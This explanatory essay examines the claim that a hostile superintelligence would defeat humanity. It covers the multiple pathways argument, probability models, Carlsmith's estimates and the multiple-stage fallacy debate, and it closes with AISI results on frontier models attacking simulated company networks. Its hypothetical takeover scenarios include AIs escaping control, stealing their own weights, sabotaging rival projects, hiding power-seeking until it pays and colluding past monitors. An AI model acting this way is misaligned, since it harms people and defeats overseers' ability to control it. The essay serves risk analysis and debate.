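# How much harm a superintelligence could do: the multiple pathways argument and the analogies used to explain it

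## The claim and the terms it uses

Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that if a superintelligence existed and acted against human interests, humanity would lose. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including science, planning and persuasion. The claim's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, devoted a chapter to the claim, "We'd Lose", in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their September 2025 book for general readers.

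The claim assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone builds a superintelligence and that it turns out hostile. People fiercely dispute both assumptions. Whether it would be hostile depends on what researchers call alignment, the work of giving an AI goals and values that keep it from harming people. A reader can think superintelligence is a century away, or expect it to be friendly, and still agree that a hostile one would beat humanity, just as one can think a nuclear war is unlikely and agree that it would be ruinous.

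"Hostile" here includes an AI that is indifferent to people, if its projects leave no room for theirs. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that neither loved nor hated people might still have another use for their atoms.

Advocates often state the whole case in one breath. *The Problem*, an online summary of the argument for alarm, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. That sentence holds a view about alignment as well as a view about who would win. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, pulls the two apart. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Written as probabilities,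 the whole case is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{hostile, if built}) \times P(\text{humanity loses, if built and hostile})$$

The claim concerns only the last factor. Someone who puts that factor at 100% but the chance of hostility at 5% gets at most a 5% chance of catastrophe. By contrast, Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that death is to come by the route in the formula, each of the three factors must be at least 99.5%. Yudkowsky's overall pessimism therefore requires near-certainty about who would win, but the claim could be quite a bit weaker and still be frightening.

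Kraus's third question makes alignment and strength harder to separate than the formula suggests. He points out that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other highly competent AI agents, and some of them might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity would not know how to steer those systems either, and that they might collude with one another and leave people out. The reply may be right, but it brings alignment back into a question that was supposed to be only about strength, because assuming that one AI is hostile does not settle whether the others are.

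### What counts as a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all the fields that matter. This excludes chess programs, which beat every human at chess but can do nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Kraus, similarly describe a system that would exceed "every human at almost every mental task". But they also write of one "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much stronger requirement. A machine could outdo every physicist, general and con artist individually and still fall short of eight billion people with laboratories, armies and a few thousand years of written knowledge.

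The choice of definition matters because a generous enough one makes the claim true automatically. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog post about a book chapter of his, notes that people take an interest in superintelligence because they assume it has the mental abilities that a world takeover requires. To avoid building in that assumption, the definition has to cover only mental tasks and leave open whether being better at them would bring victory. Kraus's main objection on this point, that "intelligence is not the same as power", applies only if the two are kept separate.

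A *capability gap* is the difference in ability between two sides in a contest, whatever caused it. The definition includes any cause because advocates compare a superintelligence with winners whose advantages have different sources. A chess engine's lead comes from calculation, while a modern army's lead over a medieval one comes mostly from accumulated technology. An AI's lead might have several sources at once. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) mentions speed of thought, work without breaks, and the ability to make copies almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes about twenty years to produce.

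A *pathway* is one distinct means by which a hostile or indifferent AI could do harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic. Pathways are different from the steps that lead up to them. In the long fictional story at the centre of the book, as Kraus retells it, an AI named Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Stealing the weights is a step that doesn't itself kill anyone, but many different pathways might include it, so a defence that prevented the theft could block several of them.

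In December 2025 Kraus still called superintelligence hypothetical, and he reported that no AI then in existence worried Yudkowsky and Soares. But AI has been getting closer to it quickly. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, said that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. A later editor's note on the same page says that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored above 89% of humans on university and law school entrance tests and on the bar exam. By September 2025, AI Frontiers was listing legal briefs, advanced mathematics and expert-level medical diagnosis among AI's achievements. The definition of superintelligence covers nearly all fields, so it is hard to predict from achievements in particular fields when such a system might be built.

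Sotala thinks it may be a mistake to wait for full superintelligence before worrying about a takeover. In his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he argues that an AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be as dangerous as one with every ability. He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and argues that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The level of ability an AI would need in each depends on the defences it faces. For example, a given skill at making pathogens is a larger threat to a world with poor defences against disease. Causing great harm also doesn't always require exceptional intelligence, since a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

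Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. AI Frontiers reports that their story is meant to suggest that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity because of its speed and its many coordinated copies. Advocates, then, think superintelligence would be enough to defeat humanity, but they do not claim it would be necessary.

### Three sizes of harm

"Lose" is vague, and many arguments go wrong because one person means extinction while another means a decade of severe harm. At least three outcomes are worth distinguishing.

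The smallest of these harms is mass death. Sotala counts an event as a catastrophe if it does serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and kills ten million or more people. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 830, out of a world population of 8.3 billion. The Second World War killed several times as many, and the survivors rebuilt.

Another harm is permanent loss of control, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens and cannot regain that power. This could happen without violence. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand more and more functions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until the systems make all the decisions. Everyone knows the arrangement is risky, but by then too much depends on it to end it, and the systems keep supplying people with things they like.

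Extinction, the outcome in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is the most severe of the three, but a more severe outcome does not always include the less severe ones. A plague could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control. The quiet handover just described might kill nobody. An AI might also wipe out humanity in an attack that destroyed the AI, leaving neither in control.

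That last possibility exposes a weakness in the standard measure of how strong an AI would have to be. Bostrom calls the required strength a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination", as Sotala quotes him. World domination is a demanding test. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the test is relative to the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler, unlike a destroyer, may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

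Sotala therefore proposed a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is superiority "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". His reason is that an AI could deliberately destroy civilisation and perish in the process. Such an AI would never have dominated the world, so it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, and an analysis that considered only that threshold would miss the catastrophe.

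His second reason concerns timing. A hostile AI might act before it was sure to win, because a rival could act first. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Every extra month of preparation improves an AI's chances if the other doesn't act, but it also gives the other another month in which to move first. The best time to act is when the second effect starts to outweigh the first, which may be while the chance of success is still slim. A failed bid for power of this kind could kill hundreds of millions of people. An AI might also want much less than control of the world, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger rivals, and do great damage in getting it.

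A smaller catastrophe can also lead to a larger one. A catastrophe that humanity survives may leave its institutions in disarray, which would make cooperation and long-term planning harder. Sotala worries that the next AI project to go out of control would then do even more damage.

Evidence about one size of harm may not settle the claim about another. A sceptic who shows that an AI could not hold the whole world against all opponents has not ruled out its killing fifty million people. Advocates with good evidence that an AI could start a terrible pandemic have supported the claim at its smallest size, but they need further argument to reach human extinction, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude.

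### How the claim developed

The claim predates the AI systems that made it famous. Yudkowsky (2008) laid it out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a scholarly volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He imagined an AI that went from working out how proteins fold to controlling molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, in about a week. He acknowledged that he had just thought up this scenario and that a smarter mind would probably find a better way. If one path were blocked, the AI would choose another.

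The chapter also uses the idea in a more modest way that later versions tend to leave out. Yudkowsky recommended that designers assume an AI will have absolute power, as a careful engineer assumes the worst load a bridge might bear. If an AI with unlimited power would hurt people, its design is wrong, whatever the AI's real limits turn out to be. One can accept this rule for engineers without believing that any actual AI would be all-powerful.

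Bostrom published a book on the subject in 2014. The title of his chapter on decisive strategic advantage ends with a question mark, and according to the publisher's description, human survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals. This emphasis differs slightly from "we'd lose", because it treats the machine's strength as the reason its goals would matter so much. Two years later, *Superintelligence FAQ*, which draws loosely on his book, addressed why anyone should think an AI that wanted to take over the world would have any chance. Part of its answer is that a lone superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with, including the people, whereas a lone human among lions would have nothing to make tools from.

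In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky presented as a forecast what had earlier been an engineer's precaution. He wrote that the likely result of facing an opposed superhuman intelligence was "a total loss", and compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top engine, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which he thought asked for far too little.

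Chapter 6 of the 2025 book is the fullest popular statement of the argument so far. According to the official online supplement, it answers readers who wonder how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, whether the idea rests on impossible technology, and whether a decisive technological lead would take long to build. The story of Sable comes afterwards. According to the *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the story carries the caveats that it is only an example and that nobody can know how events would really go.

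Yudkowsky and Soares can make such caveats without weakening their claim because of a distinction that AI Frontiers describes, between "hard calls" and "easy calls". It is an easy call that a strong chess engine will beat you, but a hard call which moves it will play. They think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and hard to predict which weapon it would use. Kraus is unpersuaded, and points out places in the story where better security at AI companies or biological laboratories might have stopped Sable. Whether such objections weaken the claim or only the example depends on how many other ways to win Sable would have had.

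## Why several pathways are thought to count for more than one

In a detailed story of an AI takeover, the AI has to escape and then become powerful without being noticed. Such a story is easy to criticize because it fails if any one step fails. Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016, that a hostile AI would have several routes to the same end, any of which might be enough, so blocking one would leave the rest open. If this *multiple pathways argument* is right, a reader can find every individual takeover story far-fetched and still have good reason to worry.

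The argument depends on the difference between a *conjunctive* outcome, which needs several things to happen together, and a *disjunctive* outcome, which any one of several things is enough to produce. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the EA Forum, a conjunctive disaster cannot be more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive disaster must be at least as likely as the most likely event that would produce it.

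### One word, three claims

People who worry about AI often say that the risk "is disjunctive", and they use the phrase for at least three different claims.

One claim is that a hostile superintelligence, if it existed, might do enormous harm through disease, cyberattacks or manipulating people, and humanity would have to block every one of these pathways. This claim bears only on who would win, the last factor in the product at the start of this discussion.

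Another argument is about the advantages AI would have over people. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 essay from MIRI, Rob Bensinger explains how an AI could come to outdo people at science. He lists speed, mathematical ability, the ease of adding hardware and skill at improving that hardware, and says that such advantages "individually suffice". He thinks it would take a coincidence for AI to reach roughly human scientific ability and then stay there long enough for society to adjust. He points out that human brains never evolved for science and can barely multiply multi-digit numbers, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in mind at once. All this may be true, but it only supports the claim that AI would become more capable than people, not that it would harm them. Somebody could accept all of Bensinger's advantages and still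 doubt that they would defeat eight billion people.

Soares argued in 2022 that ruin is the default because a great many things must go right for humanity to survive. At least one leading organisation must know how to use AI to prevent the world's destruction, and have time to do it. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an advanced AI to study. Managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

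Soares assumes that a misaligned AI would win a fight with people, and almost everything on his list is about what it would take to avoid that fight. His argument therefore can't support the claim about pathways, because it depends on that claim being true.

The survival claim explains why the two camps so often talk past each other. Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck's comment on a four-hour podcast in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky. In Rabuck's view, Patel treated human extinction as the end of a long chain, any link of which might break, while Yudkowsky thought human survival was the outcome that depended on every link holding.

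### Sotala's scheme

Sotala's 2016 post covers only one stage, how an AI might gain a decisive advantage, and describes four routes to it. In a *hardware overhang*, computers improve faster than the software that could make full use of them, so whoever finds the right algorithm can immediately run thousands or millions of AIs on cheap machines. In a *speed explosion*, an AI designs faster hardware and moves onto it, which lets it design the next generation in less time. In an *intelligence explosion*, an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs one smarter still. In the fourth route, people quietly hand over functions to AI, without any explosion. One route can also help another. Spare hardware would help either explosion, and an AI that already ran much of the economy might later find a way to become far stronger.

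Two years later Sotala widened the scheme to five questions, each with its own alternatives.

| Question | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How great an advantage does the AI gain? | Decisive or major |
| How capable must it be before it stops cooperating? | Anything from very low to very high |
| Where does its capability come from? | One AI's hardware overhang, speed explosion or intelligence explosion; a takeoff by many AIs together; a crucial capability (biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation or something else); a gradual shift of power |
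| How does it become free to act? | Escape, by manipulating people or through a technical weakness; release, for profit, for crime or terrorism, on ethical grounds, out of desperation, or because people think it weak or well-meaning; official confinement while it is really in control |
| How many AIs are there? | One or several |

The last alternative under freedom to act is that an AI gains influence without escaping. In one of Sotala's examples, Google takes strategic advice from an AI that nobody has released. The advice makes the company more powerful, then leads it into increasingly questionable decisions, while code the AI wrote sabotages rival AI projects. In another example, an AI adviser is so reliable that employees fear for their jobs if they overrule it. Security measures against escape would not prevent either case.

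The scheme is partly conjunctive, because the AI needs both a source of capability and a way of becoming free, though any one of each will do. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters usually mix the two structures, and this mixture gives Sotala's reply to the critics its force. Suppose that a takeover has three stages, that each stage has three independent routes through it, and that each route has a 40% chance of working. A story that specifies one route at each stage has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 chance of succeeding, or about 6%. But the chance that at least one route works at a given stage is 78%, and the chance of getting through all three stages is 48%. A critic could therefore be right that each of the 27 possible stories is unlikely and still badly underestimate the total chance of a takeover.

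However, the number of stories alone proves nothing. The table yields 324 combinations even without the question about cooperation, but some are incoherent, such as a takeoff by many AIs in a world with only one, and many others hardly differ. The argument depends on how probable the stories are and how they relate to one another.

### The arithmetic

If the pathways are independent, and pathway *i* would succeed with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one would succeed is

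$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The product is the chance that every pathway fails, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance that one or more succeed. Without independence nobody can compute the answer from the separate probabilities alone, but it must lie between two bounds:

$$\max(p_1,\ldots,p_n) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \min(1,\; p_1+\cdots+p_n)$$

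The chance that at least one pathway succeeds is never lower than the chance that the likeliest one does. It equals that lower bound when the less likely pathways succeed only in cases where the likeliest one does too, and it reaches the sum of all the pathways' chances when no two would ever succeed in the same circumstances.

Suppose five pathways each have a 20% chance of leading to harm. This figure is only for illustration. The chance that at least one of them leads to harm could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how often they would do so together.

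If five pathways are independent and each has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

Suppose instead that we don't know how easy a target humanity is. In half of the possible worlds it is an easy target, and each pathway has a 35% chance of succeeding. In the other half it is a hard one, and each pathway has a 5% chance. Each pathway still has a 20% chance on average. At least one succeeds in 88% of the easy worlds and 23% of the hard ones, an average of about 56%.

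Finally, suppose all five succeed or fail together because they depend on the same unknown fact. The total is then 20%, the same as for one pathway alone.

All of these totals assume that any *common premise*, meaning an assumption on which all five pathways depend, is true. If a common premise has a 50% chance of being true, and all the pathways fail if it is false, each total halves.

| How the five pathways are related | At least one succeeds, if the premise is true | At least one succeeds, if the premise has a 50% chance |
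|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 34% |
| Half easy worlds, half hard | 56% | 28% |
| Succeed or fail together | 20% | 10% |

Adding pathways can't raise the total probability above that of the common premise. With twenty independent pathways instead of five, the total is 99% before accounting for the premise, but only 49% after.

A shared premise is easy to count twice. Somebody who puts the chance of an engineered plague at 20% may already have allowed for the possibility that intelligence provides much less power than advocates suppose. If the premise that it does provide that power has a 50% chance of being true, the plague's chance must be 40% when the premise holds. Five independent pathways at 40% give 92%, and halving that gives 46%. So the same 20% can lead to 67% if the pathways share no premise, 46% if it already includes doubt about a shared premise, and 34% if it doesn't. Anyone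 who quotes a probability for a pathway ought to say which doubts it includes.

### What the pathways share

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the pathways are independent, meaning that the failure of one should not change our estimate of another's chances. This is hard to believe. If humanity stopped an engineered plague, we would learn that its institutions worked better than some people feared, or that the AI was less able than it seemed, and either discovery should lower our estimate of the AI's chances in a cyberattack. In the example with easy and hard worlds, one failure lowers the next pathway's chance of success from 20% to 17%, and four failures lower it to 10%.

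The pathways also depend on shared assumptions more basic than the quality of human institutions. Every pathway requires greater intelligence to bring power over the physical world despite *bottlenecks*, which are steps that more thinking cannot speed up much, such as slow experiments. The AI also has to get into a position to act, either by escaping or because people put it there, and avoid being caught before it is ready. Finally, the other capable AIs that Kraus expects to exist by then must not give the defenders the advantage. If any of these assumptions is false, most or all of the pathways can fail together.

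What an AI would need also depends on the size of the harm. To kill ten million people, it might need to stay hidden for only a few weeks. To hold control permanently, it would have to keep its computers powered, repaired and supplied with spare parts, if necessary without human help. The claim that an AI could take permanent control therefore rests on more premises than the claim that it could cause mass death.

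Errors in our own reasoning can also be correlated, because the same person may have judged all five pathways with the same habits of thought and blind spots. Bensinger considers the objection that a single invisible mistake could spoil many arguments at once. He sympathises, and says he isn't totally confident of a bad outcome, but he answers that the core of the worry is simple enough to fit into a tweet. His tweet includes the claim that AI is likely to far exceed human ability in science and engineering, "conferring a decisive advantage". That decisive advantage is a shared premise, and a short argument that contains one is no safer from a correlated mistake than a long argument.

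Correlation can also count against the sceptic. If pathways are negatively correlated, one tends to be open when another is closed. For example, a government with a fixed budget might neglect its computer networks to prepare for disease. The total probability is then higher than it would be if the pathways were independent, and closer to the sum of the individual probabilities. This seems less important than the shared premises, but it means that the total can exceed 67%.

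### Trying, choosing and combining

The formula gives the chance that at least one pathway would work. The AI wins with that probability only if it can try them all or tell beforehand which one will work. If five independent pathways each have a 20% chance of working, an AI that gets a single attempt and picks blindly has a 20% chance of winning. If it could inspect the defences and choose perfectly, its chance would be 67%. Better information moves its chance towards the higher figure. A superintelligence would presumably be good at gathering this information, but some of it, such as how an untested pathogen spreads, might be impossible to learn without an experiment that people could notice.

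Repeated attempts help the AI much less if a failure alerts the defenders. Suppose the AI tries the five pathways one after another and each failure halves the next one's chance of success, from 20% to 10% and so on. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 34%. If the first failure leads people to shut the AI down for good, that chance is 20%.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives reasons to expect such an effect. Carlsmith can imagine AIs stealing money or seizing infrastructure and doing real damage before a human response defeats them. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass new rules, and a bad enough scare might lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise be unthinkable. He cites how accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. AIs that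 struck early for fear of rivals, as in Sotala's scenario, would cause many such scares.

Carlsmith also describes how the process could break down. If AI abilities rise very fast, people will have little time to learn from one failure before they face a much more capable system. An AI that can wait to achieve its goals may behave well for years after release because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. And if the technical problem remains unsolved, society may keep suffering larger failures even though it can see them growing.

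The formula also doesn't account for an AI combining pathways. Carlsmith's mechanisms for gaining power include hiring or coercing human workers, spreading mistrust, weakening governments and the financial system, and threatening destruction. Several of these matter mainly because they make something else easier. A disinformation campaign that could never topple a government might still delay its response to a plague. Five pathways allow 26 combinations of two or more. Each combination is in effect another pathway with its own probability, and it may work where none of its parts would alone. The more an AI can coordinate its efforts, the more the formula understates the risk by leaving out combinations.

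### The dispute over multiplying

Carlsmith's report is best known for multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. It breaks the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The AI systems it considers would outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people could affect those plans.

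| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
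| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that wrecks humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%, which he treated as a rough estimate. The product ranged from roughly 1% to 40% with low and high guesses for the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also called the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, since such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

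Carlsmith's model is compatible with the multiple pathways argument, though it looks like the opposite. His mechanisms for gaining power all fall under the fifth premise, and an AI could use any of them. A reader fully convinced by the argument could raise that premise from 40% to 100%, which would raise the total from 5% to 13%. (The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent.) To reach Yudkowsky's near-certainty, the reader would have to change the other premises, most of which concern who builds what and whether it is aligned. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the chance was at least 5% and called that number "much too low".

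Yudkowsky objects to the method itself. He coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for splitting an outcome into stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a low overall probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, gives the standard example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put that chance at 75%.

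Arbital grants that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, but faults Silver's probabilities for the later stages. If Trump survived the first four, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chances of surviving the remaining two should have been put much higher. People find it hard to make that adjustment when they are only imagining the earlier successes. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely. They may overlook ways around a stage, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage. Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way.

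That advice goes too far. Yudkowsky had cited the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, knew of no serious alternative route to revival, and had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure, which he later fixed. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. Two bad examples, one of which he disputed, are weak evidence against the method.

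The rule that Silver and Carlsmith used is a theorem, so any mistake has to be in their inputs. Carlsmith was aware of the problem and cited Yudkowsky's criticism. He also recast his argument in three premises to see whether the answer changed, though he noted that an argument with few premises can hide how much has to happen. The answer stayed at about 5%, but he admits this is a weak check because he already had the six numbers in mind. An error like Silver's seems most likely in the fifth premise, where readers have to imagine AIs out of human control doing a trillion dollars of damage and update on it properly.

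 Someone who had actually lived through such damage might well put the chance of worse to come above 40%.

Advocates of the multiple pathways argument are open to the same charge in reverse. Their formula for independent pathways also multiplies stages, because humanity must survive every pathway. Anyone who lists enough pathways and gives each a moderate probability of causing disaster can make survival look hopeless, just as a sceptic can make disaster look impossible. A motivated pessimist can also count three kinds of pathogen as separate pathways and forget to divide the original probability among them.

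*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a short dialogue, uses this point to argue against pessimism about alignment. Its pessimist, Doomimir, says that two dozen things will change once AIs grow too strong to correct, and that people won't handle them all on the first try. Simplicia, who doubts him, objects to treating these problems as independent. If they were, and each had a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all 24 did would be only 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, each would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. The same reasoning would have "proved" that nobody could build a program that makes pleasing pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition all right. Such programs exist because those problems were not independent. A commenter adds that developers who keep discovering problems only after they occur will probably miss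 the next one too, while a record of preventing problems is grounds for some hope.

Soares had already conceded in 2022 that the items on his list were correlated, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. Some also substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor management. He thought the items were all tied to how competently humanity behaves, and he took the American government's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that it behaves incompetently. He added that making the list longer could not push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This concession changes the argument, because a dozen obstacles that all depend on competence are closer to one obstacle than to twelve. A reader who disagrees with Soares about competence therefore has little reason to be persuaded by the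 number of items.

### What follows for defence

In the independent example, closing one of the five pathways lowers the total from 67% to 59%, a drop of 8 points, although that pathway looked like a 20% danger. With easy and hard worlds, the total falls from 56% to 50%, and if all the pathways succeed or fail together, it doesn't fall at all. Turning every easy world into a hard one would lower the total from 56% to 23%, and halving the chance of a common premise would halve any of the totals.

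These results depend on the pathways being about equally dangerous. If one has a 50% chance and the other four have 5% each, closing the most dangerous one cuts the total from 59% to 19%. So anyone who dismisses a defence against disease because an AI would simply do something else needs some idea of how well the alternatives would work.

Steps shared by several pathways are attractive targets for the same reason that shared premises are. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* mentions a proposal by Barrett and Baum to draw *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a disaster back to combinations of causes, including failures of protective measures. The theft of an AI's weights is one shared step, though preventing it would do little about an AI that people had released on purpose.

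Some defences against one danger make another worse. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, considers disasters besides a hostile AI, including terrorism, authoritarian government and the capture of power by a few people. Restricting the best models to trusted users may keep them from terrorists, but it also concentrates power and leaves hospitals and small firms without the help they need to secure their networks. In one of his scenarios, a terrorist attack leads the US government to withhold all new models from the public. China starts a secret programme of its own, each side fears the other, and one of them is tempted to strike first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, similarly found that no single strategy was enough to deal with people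 misusing AI, and that measures against terrorists can conflict with the need to keep surveillance from spreading.

Defenders can also have several chances, because an attack with many steps gives them many opportunities to notice it, and the AI must get past all of them. If five monitoring systems each miss a given attack 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five miss it about 3 times in 10,000. Barak thinks that AI can usefully monitor AI because today's models, despite their faults, don't work together toward hidden goals of their own, but he accepts that this could change as they improve. If the monitors colluded, or merely shared the same blind spot, all five would miss the attack as often as one would, 20% of the time.

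## Pathways through computers, money and people

A remote employee can pay invoices, sign contracts, hire a plumber or leak the customer database using only a network connection. Banks and ministries do much of their work by sending messages and changing records, which a program with the right access can do too. A common reply to the whole argument is that an AI is only a program on a computer, with no hands, and that somebody can switch it off. Taken literally, this objection would also rule out much of what remote employees already do.

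The objection is partly right, because a program on a computer with no outside connection can affect the world only through the people who read what it writes. Its owners can turn it off if they know they should and know where every copy is. A program also needs people or machines to move anything physical. The harm an AI could do therefore depends partly on how much it could get done through a network connection before anyone turned it off. It could try to break into other computers, persuade people, or get money and use it to hire them.

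### Breaking into computers

A hostile AI that broke into networks could steal secrets and money, and use other people's machines to work from. It could also do harm directly by shutting down systems that hospitals or power companies depend on. But breaking in wouldn't guarantee lasting control, because the owners could disconnect a machine, restore it from a backup or go back to paper. To keep its access, the AI would have to avoid their notice for as long as it needed to be there.

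Much of the public evidence on how well AI can carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

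A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which did better on both ranges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

These two ranges were easy targets in important ways. AISI had already given the models access to the network. The ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

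AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. This range has much stronger security controls than the earlier ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems, and they had to work out the rest. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

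| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that a technical fault cut short |
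| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The article also lists many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and some of the network's protections. The machines ran automatic security software, but no person or AI was responding to alerts. The simulated company had no real users or cloud services, unlike most real companies. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details.

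Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results offered no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

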